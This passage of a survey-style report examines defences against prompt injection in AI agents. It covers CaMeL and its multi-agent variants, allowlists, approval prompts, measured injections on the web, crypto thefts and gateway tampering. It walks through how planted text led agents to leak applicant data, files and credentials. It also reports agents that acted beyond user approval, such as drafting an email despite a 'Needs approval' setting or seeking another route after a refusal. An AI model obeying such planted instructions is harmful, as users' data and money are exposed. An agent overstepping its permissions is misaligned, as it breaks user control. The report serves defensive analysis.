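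Protection for one agent does not automatically extend to a group. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) gave each of three cooperating agents its own copy of CaMeL, using GPT-5.2 and no data policies. A user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. An attacker had planted an instruction in the applicant database. The central agent's privileged model never saw this instruction, but its program put the summary into a request to the notification agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its privileged model read the planted instruction and emailed the applicants' data to an outsider.

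Peters-Gill and colleagues also proved that if such agents can pass results to one another freely and even one of their tools returns untrusted content, some user request will let that content influence a plan. Their fix sends instructions and data between agents separately and keeps the labels attached. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded an average of 12.9% of the time across five models without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the fix. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so the preset attacks were too weak to show how much CaMeL helps a model like that.

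Separate copies of CaMeL stopped the attack from the OMNI-LEAK study in all five trials. In that attack, planted text made a database agent open a private table. To work, the attack has to change the database agent's own plan, which CaMeL prevents.

Even a correct proof covers only the policy as written. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, notes that CaMeL assumes correct policies and an honest request, and that several permitted movements of data may add up to a forbidden one. For example, a policy might let an assistant copy a contract into a shared folder and email files from that folder to a supplier. If the label doesn't stay with the contract when the assistant copies it, the supplier can receive the contract even though every step was permitted.

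*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) also lists trust in the initial request as a gap. An attacker could exploit it with links like the Copilot ones that ran a prompt on the user's behalf. The privileged model would receive the attacker's text as the user's request and plan accordingly, and only the policies could then prevent data theft.

None of these designs ensures that what the user reads is true. Costa and colleagues point out that a hostile email could make the quarantined model return an empty summary.

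False content is a bigger problem for agents that operate a graphical interface, because the screen they act on may be untrusted. A plan can specify which button to click, but the agent still has to recognise that button on the screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) tested a version of CaMeL for such agents. A fake cookie notice could still trick the agent into clicking despite some of the added checks, and an attack on the screen's pixels got past even the strictest ones.

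### What protection costs

Willison quotes the CaMeL paper's claim that the system "effectively solves the AgentDojo benchmark". Other researchers later confirmed in tests that very few attacks succeed against CaMeL, but their results suggest that it also prevents much ordinary work.

*SecureClaw* (2026) ran an adapted version of CaMeL on all of AgentDojo. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw, a competing system, completed 59. SecureClaw's developers had a stake in the comparison and had to adapt CaMeL to run it, so CaMeL might do better if its own designers ran the test.

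Garby and colleagues, who also have a competing system, found a similar drop in completed runs in the bank setting. CaMeL finished 18 of 48 runs with its policies on, about half as many as with them off. It blocked every attack in those 18 runs. In 97 of the 144 combinations of a user's task and an attack, the attack needed a tool call that would never appear in the program for the user's task. Separating planning from reading should defeat those attacks without any policy. The policies matter for the other 47, in which the user's task already includes the kind of action the attacker wants.

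*The Devil is in the Context* reports that, on a set of newer cases, attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time without a defence and 2.5% of the time with CaMeL, which completed 27.5% of tasks. A filter let through 7.5% of attacks and kept 90% of tasks working. These rates are all multiples of 2.5%, which is consistent with a set of 40 cases. If there were 40, CaMeL stopped only two more attacks than the filter, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

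*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison, covering ten defences and five models. An automated attacker revised its text up to six times, based only on whether earlier versions had worked. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but on four of the five models it also reduced the number of ordinary tasks completed more than any other defence did.

Two less restrictive designs came closer to a usable compromise. Progent limits an agent's tool calls to those that fit the user's request. ROPE requires sensitive details, such as a payment recipient, to come from the user. Each reduced the share of tasks completed by at most 7 percentage points, and attacks succeeded no more than 11% of the time in any task category. Ma also helped develop ROPE, so an outside test would be better evidence. Most of the main results come from small models, including GPT-4o mini from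 2024.

CaMeL seems to reduce task completion less as models improve. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it without policies on AssetOpsBench, a test of professional tasks that one agent divides among others. It lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points over five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. A better model can write a program that handles data the model hasn't seen. But it can't complete a task that the policy forbids, so better models will not remove the loss that Garby and colleagues measured.

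These designs also require more computation. For agents that operate a graphical interface, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* reports an overhead of 1.88 times the undefended agent's tokens for a version of CaMeL and 29.6 times for a version of FIDES. The FIDES version sends the full history back to its planning model at every step, while the CaMeL version plans once.

A poor adaptation can also lose the security benefit. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted CaMeL and Progent to agents that work by running shell commands, and tested each on five models with 200 cases per model. Nine of the ten comparisons showed no clear reduction in successful attacks. Progent also cut the share of tasks completed by 64% to 75% on three of the four models measured. The researchers limit their conclusion to their own adaptations. One likely difficulty is that a shell command can do almost anything, so a policy that recognises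 tools by name has little basis for deciding what to block.

### Open-ended tasks

Requests are hardest to protect when they let someone else's text determine the action. Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by how much the user had specified. "Change my address to this one" specifies everything. "Pay the bill in this file" specifies the action but leaves the amount and recipient to the file. "Do everything on my to-do list" leaves even the actions open. With no defence, attacks on GPT-4o mini succeeded 87.5% of the time when the actions were open, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% in the other two categories.

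Filters have particular trouble when the agent has to follow a list of instructions in a file, because hostile text can look like another item on the list. System designs can block the attack, but often only by preventing the agent from completing the task. FIDES failed many of the bank tasks because its policy no longer allowed the agent to make a payment once the agent had read a file of instructions.

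A capable model can also undo the protection while carrying out a user's request. Garby and colleagues asked CaMeL, with its policies turned off, to read a file and follow the instructions in it precisely. The privileged model could not see the file, so it wrote a program that could carry out whichever tool call the file named. An attacker who wrote the file could therefore choose the agent's actions, and two attacks succeeded.

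Developers can reduce this problem by limiting the model to a short list of permitted actions. In FIDES, for example, a quarantined model chooses among scheduling a meeting, forwarding an email and sending an out-of-office reply. Developers can also make the agent ask the user before it acts on untrusted text. Either way, they have to decide in advance what a stranger's message may cause the assistant to do.

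Adding such controls to an existing product can take a lot of work. In 2025, *Operationalizing CaMeL* still described CaMeL as an academic prototype. Kashyap and colleagues note that to use CaMeL, a company would have to rebuild the software that manages its agent's tool calls. Some shipped products already apply a simpler version of the idea. For example, GitHub's optional lockdown mode in effect gives issues and comments on public repositories an integrity label based on their author.

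## Permissions, outgoing traffic and user approval

Most products rely on more ordinary limits than CaMeL or FIDES. A company can limit what its assistant can open, restrict where it can send data, or require a person to approve its actions. The first two work even if the model follows injected instructions, while approval depends on the person noticing the attack.

### Narrow access

Read-only access to a mailbox prevents a hostile email from making the assistant send or delete mail, but the assistant may still use another tool to pass on what it reads. Embrace The Red's *How Deep Research Agents Can Leak Your Data* showed that ChatGPT's Deep Research could send data from one connected source to another. OpenAI had limited custom tools to searching and fetching, but even a search request sends text to the service being searched.

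Broad permissions are also a poor guide to what a tool can do. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), three people labeled 120 tools by their possible effects, such as spending money or deleting something. Labels derived from OAuth-style permissions (read, write or administer) matched theirs exactly for 16.7% of the tools. Labels from a language model that read the tools' descriptions matched exactly for 72.5%.

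Short-lived tokens limit how long a stolen token can be used, but prompt injection doesn't require stealing one. Ending access after each task would help more, but products don't always allow it. Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five commercial agents in May and June for *How Agents Ask for Permission* and could not withdraw a folder permission from Claude Cowork within the app. New sessions started without the permission, but old ones still had it when the user reopened them.

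A browser agent can act in every account the browser is signed in to. A user can keep a bank or mail account out of its reach by signing in to that account only in a separate browser profile. According to 9to5Google, Chrome has a narrower form of separation, in which Gemini can use only sites related to the task or data the user has shared with it. Separation also matters because a signed-in agent may be able to grant new access by itself. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) reports that text on a web page could make browser agents authorise access the user never mentioned in the task. It proposes that the server receiving the approval run a check that doesn't depend on the model.

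### Connectors that change after approval

PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* tracked 2,517 connectors from mid-May to the end of June 2026 and found that 931 (37%) changed. PromptArmor counted many changes besides those to permissions, such as new tools, rewritten tool descriptions and different inputs, but the headline of Antipov's July report described the result as a third of connectors changing their permissions.

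Changes to OAuth permissions themselves were much rarer. Connectors requested 86 new permissions in total. At most 3.4% of the connectors in the sample requested any, and the actual share is lower because Slack's connector alone went from one permission to 34. Just as important for safety, 21 connectors that could only read gained tools that create, edit or delete content.

Under OAuth, an existing token can't use a new permission until the user approves it, but a new tool may need no fresh approval if it uses a permission the user has already granted. During the study, Dropbox's connector grew from 8 tools to 24, and the number marked destructive rose from zero to four. PromptArmor says such changes rarely come with a notice or a new request for consent. Also, 283 connectors began adding their own instructions to the model's context, so a connector could start to influence the model's behavior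 after a company had already reviewed it.

The two catalogues listed only 1,442 connectors between them in early May, so the sample must include some that appeared during the study. PromptArmor watched these for less than six weeks, so the share that change in a full six weeks may be higher than 37%. Many of the changes were probably harmless, though, and PromptArmor sells a service that monitors such changes. Antipov adds that 189 of 487 Claude connectors may pass requests to other AI companies, so a user who approves a connector may also be sharing data with companies they have never heard of.

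### Restricting outgoing traffic

An allowlist prevents theft only if no attacker can read what the assistant sends to any address on the list. Many useful services fail that condition because they store data for anyone who opens an account, including an attacker. This is how data left Superhuman and Claude Cowork. Willison's *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”* describes a similar flaw from November 2025 in Antigravity, Google's coding tool. Its default allowlist included a site that lets users set up a page and read the requests sent to it.

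A network setting's label can also be misleading. According to Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, Anthropic's documentation described Claude's default setting in 2025 as allowing access only to package managers, which supply software, but Claude could also reach Anthropic's own service.

Shortening the list of allowed domains helps, but the list can't distinguish between two accounts on the same domain. A list that allows GitHub, for example, allows public repositories as well as the company's private ones. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, an automated reviewer checks whether a repository is public, private or trusted before Claude sends code to it.

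An allowlist also restricts only the traffic that passes through it. According to Anthropic, one list in Claude for Government covers commands in Claude's isolated environment and the tool that fetches web pages, but not web searches or connectors. If a hostile email made Claude forward a message through a mail connector, that list wouldn't block the message.

Another approach restricts which exact addresses the assistant can open. Claude's web-fetching tool was supposed to open only addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, which stopped the model from writing private data into a new address. But the tool could also follow links on pages it had already fetched. In July 2026, Willison described how Ayush Paul had used this exception to extract a user's name, home city and employer through the model's choice of links. Anthropic has since removed the exception.

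Blocking outside images closes one way to steal data without a click, but the block has to apply everywhere the assistant's output can appear. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email the user's own inbox without approval. According to Willison's account from May 2026, opening such a message loaded outside images even though no outsider received the email, and the image requests could leak links that let an attacker download the user's files.

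### Lockdown Mode and comparable settings

OpenAI launched Lockdown Mode for workplace versions of ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 and began extending it to personal accounts on 4 June. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), the optional setting limits browsing to stored copies of pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. It also switches off Deep Research, agent mode and several other features that could carry data out.

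A hostile instruction in an uploaded file or a stored page can still reach the model and distort its answer. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* also warns that some risk of data theft remains, particularly through connected apps. On personal accounts, the setting blocks apps' live access and write actions when these conflict with its protections. In larger workplaces, administrators choose which apps and actions to allow. OpenAI advises them against allowing write actions whose results an attacker could see.

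Willison (2026) welcomed Lockdown Mode because its restrictions don't depend on a model's judgement. He also inferred from its existence that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect users against determined attackers. But fixed restrictions can have gaps. According to TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment*, the bypass that Check Point found used popup windows, which escaped restrictions that applied to the rest of a preview. OpenAI has fixed that gap but has published no figures on how many attacks Lockdown Mode stops.

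According to PromptArmor, Anthropic gives administrators separate settings for running code, for network access and for the domains Claude's code may contact. Harmonic Security's *Securing Claude Cowork* reports that Enterprise customers can restrict 19 capabilities by role, but that scheduled tasks, which run unattended, have no separate switch.

Google mostly applies its protections automatically. *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes fixed rules that require user confirmation, clean up web addresses and restrict which tools Gemini can use in sequence. Google can change these rules quickly without retraining a model. According to Google's help page, Gemini may also leave suspicious content out of an answer or decline to answer. The page does not describe a switch like Lockdown Mode.

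Microsoft lets administrators stop Copilot from using email from outside the organisation, but this control is off by default. If it works as described, it would have blocked the route that EchoLeak and ReLeak used. It would also stop a sales team from asking Copilot about emails from customers. Topedia's *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* explains that the rule checks only the sender's domain, not the content, so a hostile message that a colleague forwards would presumably get through. According to Microsoft, a separate control blocks Copilot's web searches when a prompt contains selected types of sensitive data.

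| Control | What it switches off or restricts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Lockdown Mode | Live browsing, web images, Deep Research, agent mode, file downloads and network access for code made in Canvas | Stored pages, uploads, memory, network access in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and apps that administrators allow |
| Anthropic's administrator settings | Code execution, network access and other capabilities, as the administrator chooses | Whatever stays on, including permitted domains that accept uploads |
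| Google's automatic protections | Suspicious content, some web addresses and some sequences of tools | Attacks that the filters and rules miss |
| Microsoft's external email rule | Copilot's use of email from outside the organisation | Forwarded text, files and web pages |
| Microsoft's web search rule | Searches when a prompt contains chosen kinds of sensitive data | Sensitive text of other kinds, and ways out other than search |

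### Whether users notice a harmful request

Users approve nearly everything an agent asks to do. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission requests, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later reported 97%. These rates alone don't prove that users are careless, since most requests are probably safe. But users rejected 39% of Claude's plans and only 3% of individual permission requests, which suggests that they look more closely at plans. A plan also gives them more to disagree with for reasons unrelated to safety.

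Anthropic tested whether people would notice a dangerous approval request. It hired 1,053 testers through a research company to do coding tasks, and each saw one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary requests. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was arguing for replacing approval requests with an automated check.

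Yan found much better judgement among people who don't work in software. In the study, 34 participants each approved or refused 18 actions by a simulated assistant, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. On average, participants blocked 59.6% of those seven actions. Twelve people let the assistant read their bank transactions, 12 let it read private messages, and 30 let it make an unrequested call to an airport.

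The conditions probably explain much of the difference. In Yan's study, nobody was attacking the assistant, participants read plain descriptions of each action, and they had reason to refuse more than a third of the requests. In real use, a harmful request may follow hundreds of ordinary ones, and an attacker may have made it look routine.

Requests can also be hard to understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. Actions ran with automatic approval in 80 of them, and in 31 the request showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files.

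Some approval settings also give users less control than they appear to. Michael and Roesner set a Claude tool to "Needs approval", but Claude created an email draft without asking and explained that it had inferred permission from their request. They could prevent this only by blocking the tool. ChatGPT's agent mode gave them no way to set permissions for its remote browser. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that even a refusal may not stop an agent, because agents often look for another route.

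### The case for asking rarely

Users read frequent approval requests less carefully because careful reading almost never catches anything harmful. If an assistant asks 50 times a day and one request in 10,000 is harmful, a user would have to read every request for about 200 days to catch one. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to keep working rather than growing trust. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

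Asking less often can therefore stop more attacks, but only if the software asks at the right moments. Suppose that a share s of harmful actions triggers a request, and that users refuse a share a of those requests. Approval then stops

s × a

of the harmful actions. If the assistant asks about everything, s is 1, and the late-session refusal rate of 5% in Anthropic's test means that approval stops 5% of harmful actions. If asking rarely keeps the refusal rate at 17%, approval stops more than that as long as the requests cover at least 30% of harmful actions. Even with full coverage, it would miss 83% of them.

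Yan's results don't show this benefit. When a model filtered the requests, participants saw 10 instead of 18, including all seven unwanted actions. They blocked 53.9% of the unwanted actions, compared with 59.6% without the filter. That difference could easily be due to chance, and 18 requests may be too few to tire anyone. A third group set rules in advance to allow, ask about or never permit each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the unwanted actions they were asked about. Overall, this group blocked only about 40% of the unwanted actions.

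Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, uses a classifier to review actions in the user's place. The classifier sees the user's messages and the proposed tool call but not the text that tools return, so instructions in a hostile email can't influence it directly. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that Anthropic had shown to its testers. The testers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have blocked 89.6%. However, an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. At the time, Anthropic wrote that auto mode could not replace careful human review of high-stakes systems.

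The evidence that auto mode stops prompt injection is weaker than Anthropic's headline result suggests. Trajectory Labs, an outside tester, made 720 attempts on each of three Claude models with auto mode on, and none succeeded. But with all permission checks bypassed, the average success rate was only 0.09%, or about two successes in 2,160 attempts if the same three models were tested, so the test can't show how much protection auto mode added. The attacks were also developed against an older model. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, August 2026) describes an attack by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who said it worked 80% of the time.

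On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. More users may now depend on the classifier, rather than an approval request, to catch a harmful email. Anthropic's figures come from Claude Code, where a command that deletes a database looks dangerous in almost any context. Whether forwarding an email is harmful depends on its contents and recipient.

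## What has been seen in real use

There is very little public evidence that criminals have used prompt injection to steal mail or files from connected accounts. Many reports describe prompt injection "in the wild", which may mean that someone found hostile text on a website, that an attacker tried an injection on a working assistant, or that a victim lost something. Demonstrations by researchers are a separate kind of evidence. For example, The Hacker News' *Amazon Kiro Prompt Injection Can Exfiltrate Sensitive Data Through Kiro Powers* (2026) describes how content planted in a project could make Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, leak sensitive data after the user opened the project and messaged the agent. The article shows that Kiro had a flaw, but not that anyone stole data from its users.

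### Planted text on the public web

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. The addresses made up about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of websites. The search produced 27,860 matches, but many were harmless, such as tutorials about prompt injection. After manual checks, the researchers confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000.

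Another 3,312 injections came from two services that scan the internet for connected servers, bringing the total to 15,387. The shares for each apparent aim add up to more than 100% because one injection can have several aims.

| Apparent aim | Injections | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI, mostly by making it produce junk | 8,894 | 57.8% |
| Stop AI from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 26.6% |
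| Reveal whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | 20.1% |
| Override the AI's instructions for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 17.1% |
| Promote a product, website or person | 1,521 | 9.9% |
| Steal data | 13 | 0.1% |

Nine of the 13 attempts to steal data targeted only the AI system's standing instructions. The other four targeted secrets, making them the closest match to the thefts researchers have demonstrated.

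The share of injections that counts as harmful depends on the definition. Khodayari and colleagues class all disruption as offensive, but much of it probably comes from website owners trying to interfere with programs that copy their pages. If pranks, junk output and promotion don't count, the clearly harmful injections are the 13 attempts at theft and 157 attempts to make an AI run damaging commands, which together make up at most 1.1% of the total. Adding attempts to alter a model or remove its restrictions would raise the figure to about 3%.

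Most of the prompt injections found in Common Crawl (80.6%) were planted by website operators on their own sites. Only 1.8% were in visitors' comments and posts, although Invariant Labs used this route in its GitHub demonstration.

Most of the planted text was also ineffective. Khodayari and colleagues gave 13 models pages containing 100 of the injections, in four formats, and asked for a summary. Small models followed the injected instruction in 4.2% of runs, and proprietary commercial models did so in 0.6%. The models had no private data or tools for leaking it, so these rates don't measure data theft.

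The scan could have missed the most dangerous texts. It looked for known phrases, mostly open commands to ignore earlier instructions. In Rahman and Kim's experiments, the requests that worked on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, looked like a routine part of the task, so a search for typical injection phrases would probably miss them. Common Crawl also leaves out pages behind a login, and a hostile website can be set up to show its planted text only to AI agents.

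Google reported a similar scan in April 2026, using several monthly editions of Common Crawl, each with two to three billion pages. It searched for common injection phrases, had Gemini judge the intent of each match, and had people review the results. Most of the injections were pranks, guidance for AI summaries, or attempts to promote a business or keep AI agents away. A small number aimed to steal data, and the example Google gave was a website author's experiment. Google found no significant use of the more advanced theft methods that researchers had published in 2025.

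The number of malicious injections Google found rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google did not publish the totals, so readers cannot tell whether the rise was due to chance. An increase from 50 to 66 easily could be, but one from 1,000 to 1,320 would be hard to explain that way.

None of this measures how much hostile text reaches private inboxes, the route that EchoLeak, ShadowLeak and ReLeak used. Someone who wants to steal from one company can email the text to an employee, so they have no reason to publish it on a website. Mail providers and email-filtering companies are best placed to count such messages.

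### Attempts by criminals

Some of the planted text clearly comes from criminals. *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a scam page advertising "military glasses". The page contained 24 hidden injection attempts, apparently designed to make an AI reviewer approve the advertisement. Unit 42 called this the first reported case of its kind, but knew of no confirmed success against an advertisement checker in actual use.

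Unit 42 also found pages with instructions for agents to send money, buy products or delete databases. Its conclusion that attackers have "actively weaponized" indirect injection is a fair description of their intentions, but Unit 42 rates severity by the action requested, not by what happened. One case it rates "critical" is a line in the footer of what looks like a personal website, requesting a company's contact details from an AI.

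Other security companies have reported similar findings. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* covers ten texts that Forcepoint found, some of them meant to commit fraud or steal API keys, the credentials that programs use to access a service. The magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns that Zscaler documented, one that ran a payment scam through fake software documentation and another that impersonated a cryptocurrency service. In both, the attackers pushed their pages up the search results so that agents would be more likely to find them. That effort suggests they expected to make money. All three companies sell security products and have an interest in presenting the threat as serious.

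Attackers have also used prompt injection to avoid detection rather than to steal data. The Hacker News' *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis* (2026) reports that a hacking group put an injection in a malicious script to interfere with AI tools that analyse code.

*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August 2026 that criminals were developing tools for indirect injection against AI agents. Four months earlier, Google had concluded that attackers had not yet turned the published research into something they could use at scale. Ready-made tools would lower the cost of developing an attack, so criminals could profit from attacks that succeed less often. The development of these tools shows that some criminals expect them to be useful, but not that anyone has used them to steal data.

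### A confirmed loss

Prompt injection has caused at least one reported loss of money. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) reports that an attacker used a message on the social network X to trick two AI agents, Grok and Bankrbot, into transferring cryptocurrency worth $150,000 to $200,000. The entry is another of OECD's short AI-generated summaries.

This case resembles the attacks on customer-service chatbots more than the theft of someone's mail. The attacker wrote directly to agents that controlled someone else's wallet. Checking who was allowed to order a transfer could have stopped the attack.

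The loss was also unusually easy to see, because cryptocurrency transfers generally appear in a public record and the owner can tell that the money is gone. The copying of an email is harder to notice because the original stays in the mailbox.

### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance after using one of the exchange's own AI tools to get further into its systems. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) traces the attack to June, when an engineer who worked on Binance's wallets downloaded a compromised developer tool. Binance replaced his computer and reset his credentials, but the attackers had already learned about his job and colleagues. In September, they approached another engineer with a fake job offer and had him download a coding test that contained malware.

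Muncaster (2026) reports in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* that on 20 October the attackers accessed the AI tool from the second engineer's computer and used it to compromise the computers of two employees who worked on the wallets. One of these held a credential for deploying software on Binance's systems. Nine days later, the attackers used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that approves transfers.

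It is unknown whether the attackers used prompt injection. In its account of 3 November, Binance says that they used the tool but doesn't explain how. They could have used its normal functions from the engineer's computer, which would be ordinary misuse of stolen access. They could also have typed instructions that tricked it (direct injection) or planted text for it to read while it was working for his colleagues (indirect injection). Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls, but it would have had good reason to do so in any of these cases.

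Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, considers the use of the victim's own AI tool the only new element of the Binance hack. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he lists the other steps, including a fake recruiter, a malicious file and an overly broad deployment permission, and says that "None of it required a model."

The theft is therefore good evidence that an internal AI tool can help an intruder who has already taken over an employee's computer, but not that a stranger can get in by sending an email. The attackers also took cryptocurrency, and Binance noticed that at once, whereas a company might never notice a copied file.

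### Why thefts could go unseen

A hijacked assistant still uses the owner's valid token, so the mail service's records show the owner's assistant reading the owner's mail, as usual. The lawyer 이 (2026), in *[AI & LAW] 사상 최대 8조4000억 무단 인출, AI 사용했을까*, argues in a Korean newspaper column that companies therefore have to check whether an action is part of the permitted work, as well as who signed in. He recommends recording what an AI system read, which functions it used and who approved important actions.

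Without the first of these records, an investigator may be unable to find the cause. Suppose an assistant reads forty emails and then opens an unfamiliar web address. A log of only the tool calls shows both actions but not which email led to the second. A log of the full text would show that too, but it would also be another copy of the mailbox that someone could steal. The column therefore recommends that companies limit what they keep, how long they keep it and who can see it.

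Victims may also fail to suspect the assistant, because its summary may have looked completely normal. If a thief uses a stolen password-reset link to take over an account, the owner will probably blame a weak password or a phishing email (a message that tricks someone into giving up their credentials).

Public reporting has gaps too. A provider that fixes a flaw on its own servers has less need to publish a CVE number. Radware publicly disclosed ShadowLeak about six weeks after OpenAI had fixed it. During those weeks, a company investigating an unexplained leak would not have known to look for this attack. When a vendor says nobody exploited a flaw, as Microsoft did for some of the Copilot attacks, outsiders can't tell how thoroughly it searched or how far back its records went.

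The number of thefts that become public depends on how many occur, how often someone recognises them and how often the victim or provider then discloses them. If T is the number of thefts, d the share that someone recognises and r the share of those that become public, the expected number of public cases is

T × d × r

Suppose, as an invented example, that there are 1,000 thefts, someone recognises one in a hundred, and one in ten of those becomes public. On average, one case would become public. If the cases are independent, there is still a 37% chance that none would. When detection is poor, a lack of known cases is therefore weak evidence that no thefts have happened. It is equally weak evidence that hidden thefts exist, since the true number of thefts could be zero.

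### Whether older methods pay better

There may be few known thefts because criminals have easier ways to make money. Google suggests that attackers used to consider indirect injection exotic and difficult, and that even when they hijacked an AI system, it often couldn't carry out their instructions reliably. But an attacker with someone's password can search the mailbox directly and return to it later.

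Criminals have also found profitable uses for their own AI, which don't require hijacking anyone's assistant. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) reports that a criminal used a group of AI agents to steal credentials on a large scale. According to OECD's *AI-Driven Attacks Fuel Major Crypto Thefts in 2026* (2026), another AI-generated summary, thieves had stolen more than $600 million in cryptocurrency by April, with North Korean groups using AI to deceive people and search for software flaws.

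The Binance theft was worth more than 30,000 times as much as the theft through Grok and Bankrbot. But this comparison favours older methods because it covers only stolen money, which is easy to notice and count. Attacks using older methods can also go unreported. Segal points out that an employee who ran malware during a job interview has a reason not to report it, because that would reveal they were looking for another job.

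Google expects the economics of prompt injection to change as assistants become more capable and AI makes attacks cheaper. If criminals prefer older methods only because they currently pay better, injection could spread quickly once companies block those easier methods or criminals get good tools. A low number of thefts today would then be weak evidence about next year's number.

Providers could help settle the question by searching their old records each time they fix a flaw. They would need to publish how many accounts they checked, what period the records covered, whether the records included the text the assistant had read, and how many thefts they found. If thorough searches kept finding nothing, the explanation based on older methods would become much more convincing. Mail providers could also report how many injections they find per million messages and how many of those an assistant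 retrieved.

Decoys would provide a more direct test. Researchers could set up two groups of otherwise identical mailboxes, connect one group to assistants that regularly summarise the mail, and put unique fake credentials in every mailbox. Any attempt to use a credential would then identify the mailbox it came from. Phishing and stolen passwords should affect both groups about equally, so if thieves used more credentials from the connected mailboxes, the difference would estimate how many thefts the assistants had made possible. The mailboxes would have to receive realistic amounts of outside mail, and if such thefts are rare, the test would need a great many mailboxes.

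## What a gateway operator can read and change

The operator of a gateway between an assistant and its model can read every message in plain text and change the model's reply after the model writes it. This makes an attack easier for the operator than for a stranger who emails the assistant, because the stranger succeeds only if the model follows the hostile text.

Companies use gateways because they need only one key and one bill for all their providers, and because the gateway can switch to another provider when one fails. Some gateways also sell access more cheaply than the provider does, or in countries the provider doesn't serve. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (Wang and Tian, 2026) names OpenRouter, LiteLLM, Cloudflare AI Gateway and Portkey as common examples. OpenRouter is a commercial service, while LiteLLM is open-source software that a company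 can run on its own servers.

### How a gateway handles a request

Applications normally reach a provider through TLS (Transport Layer Security), the standard encryption for web connections. TLS protects data between the two ends of a connection, and with a gateway, one of those ends is the gateway. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, describe how it handles a request:

1. The application sends the request with a key that the gateway's operator issued.
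2. The gateway decrypts the request and checks the key.
3. It picks a provider and one of the operator's accounts there, and attaches that account's key.
4. It opens a second encrypted connection and sends the request to the provider.
5. It receives the reply, passes it back to the application and records the number of tokens for billing.

The operator can read the text without breaking any encryption because the application's developer chose to send requests to the gateway. A request may pass through several gateways, for instance when a reseller buys access from a larger reseller. The developer chooses only the first gateway and usually can't see the others.

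### What passes through from a mailbox

A mail assistant sends its whole context to the model with every request, so the gateway handles all the mail the assistant retrieves, along with any files, calendar entries and draft replies. It also handles every tool call the model sends back.

The gateway operator usually doesn't receive the access token for the mailbox, because the connector's software sends it straight to Google. The operator therefore can't sign in and browse the account. But the retrieved mail may contain sign-in codes or password-reset links, which would let the operator into other accounts. Some gateways, including LiteLLM, can also forward requests to MCP servers, and may then hold credentials for those services.

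The operator can also use the owner's token without obtaining a copy of it. If the gateway replaces a harmless tool call with one that forwards a private message, the application runs the new call with the owner's valid token. The model's resistance to prompt injection doesn't help, because the gateway makes the change after the model replies. CaMeL would protect less against a gateway than against a hostile email, because its interpreter trusts the program that the privileged model writes. A gateway could rewrite that program to include the attacker's address as if the user had supplied it. Limits that the application enforces after the reply arrives, such as a fixed list of recipients or an approval request, would still apply.

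The operator could also change the request, either by adding instructions labeled as the application developer's, which providers train models to rank above the user's, or by sending it to a cheaper model and charging for the expensive one.

### Gateways that attacked their users

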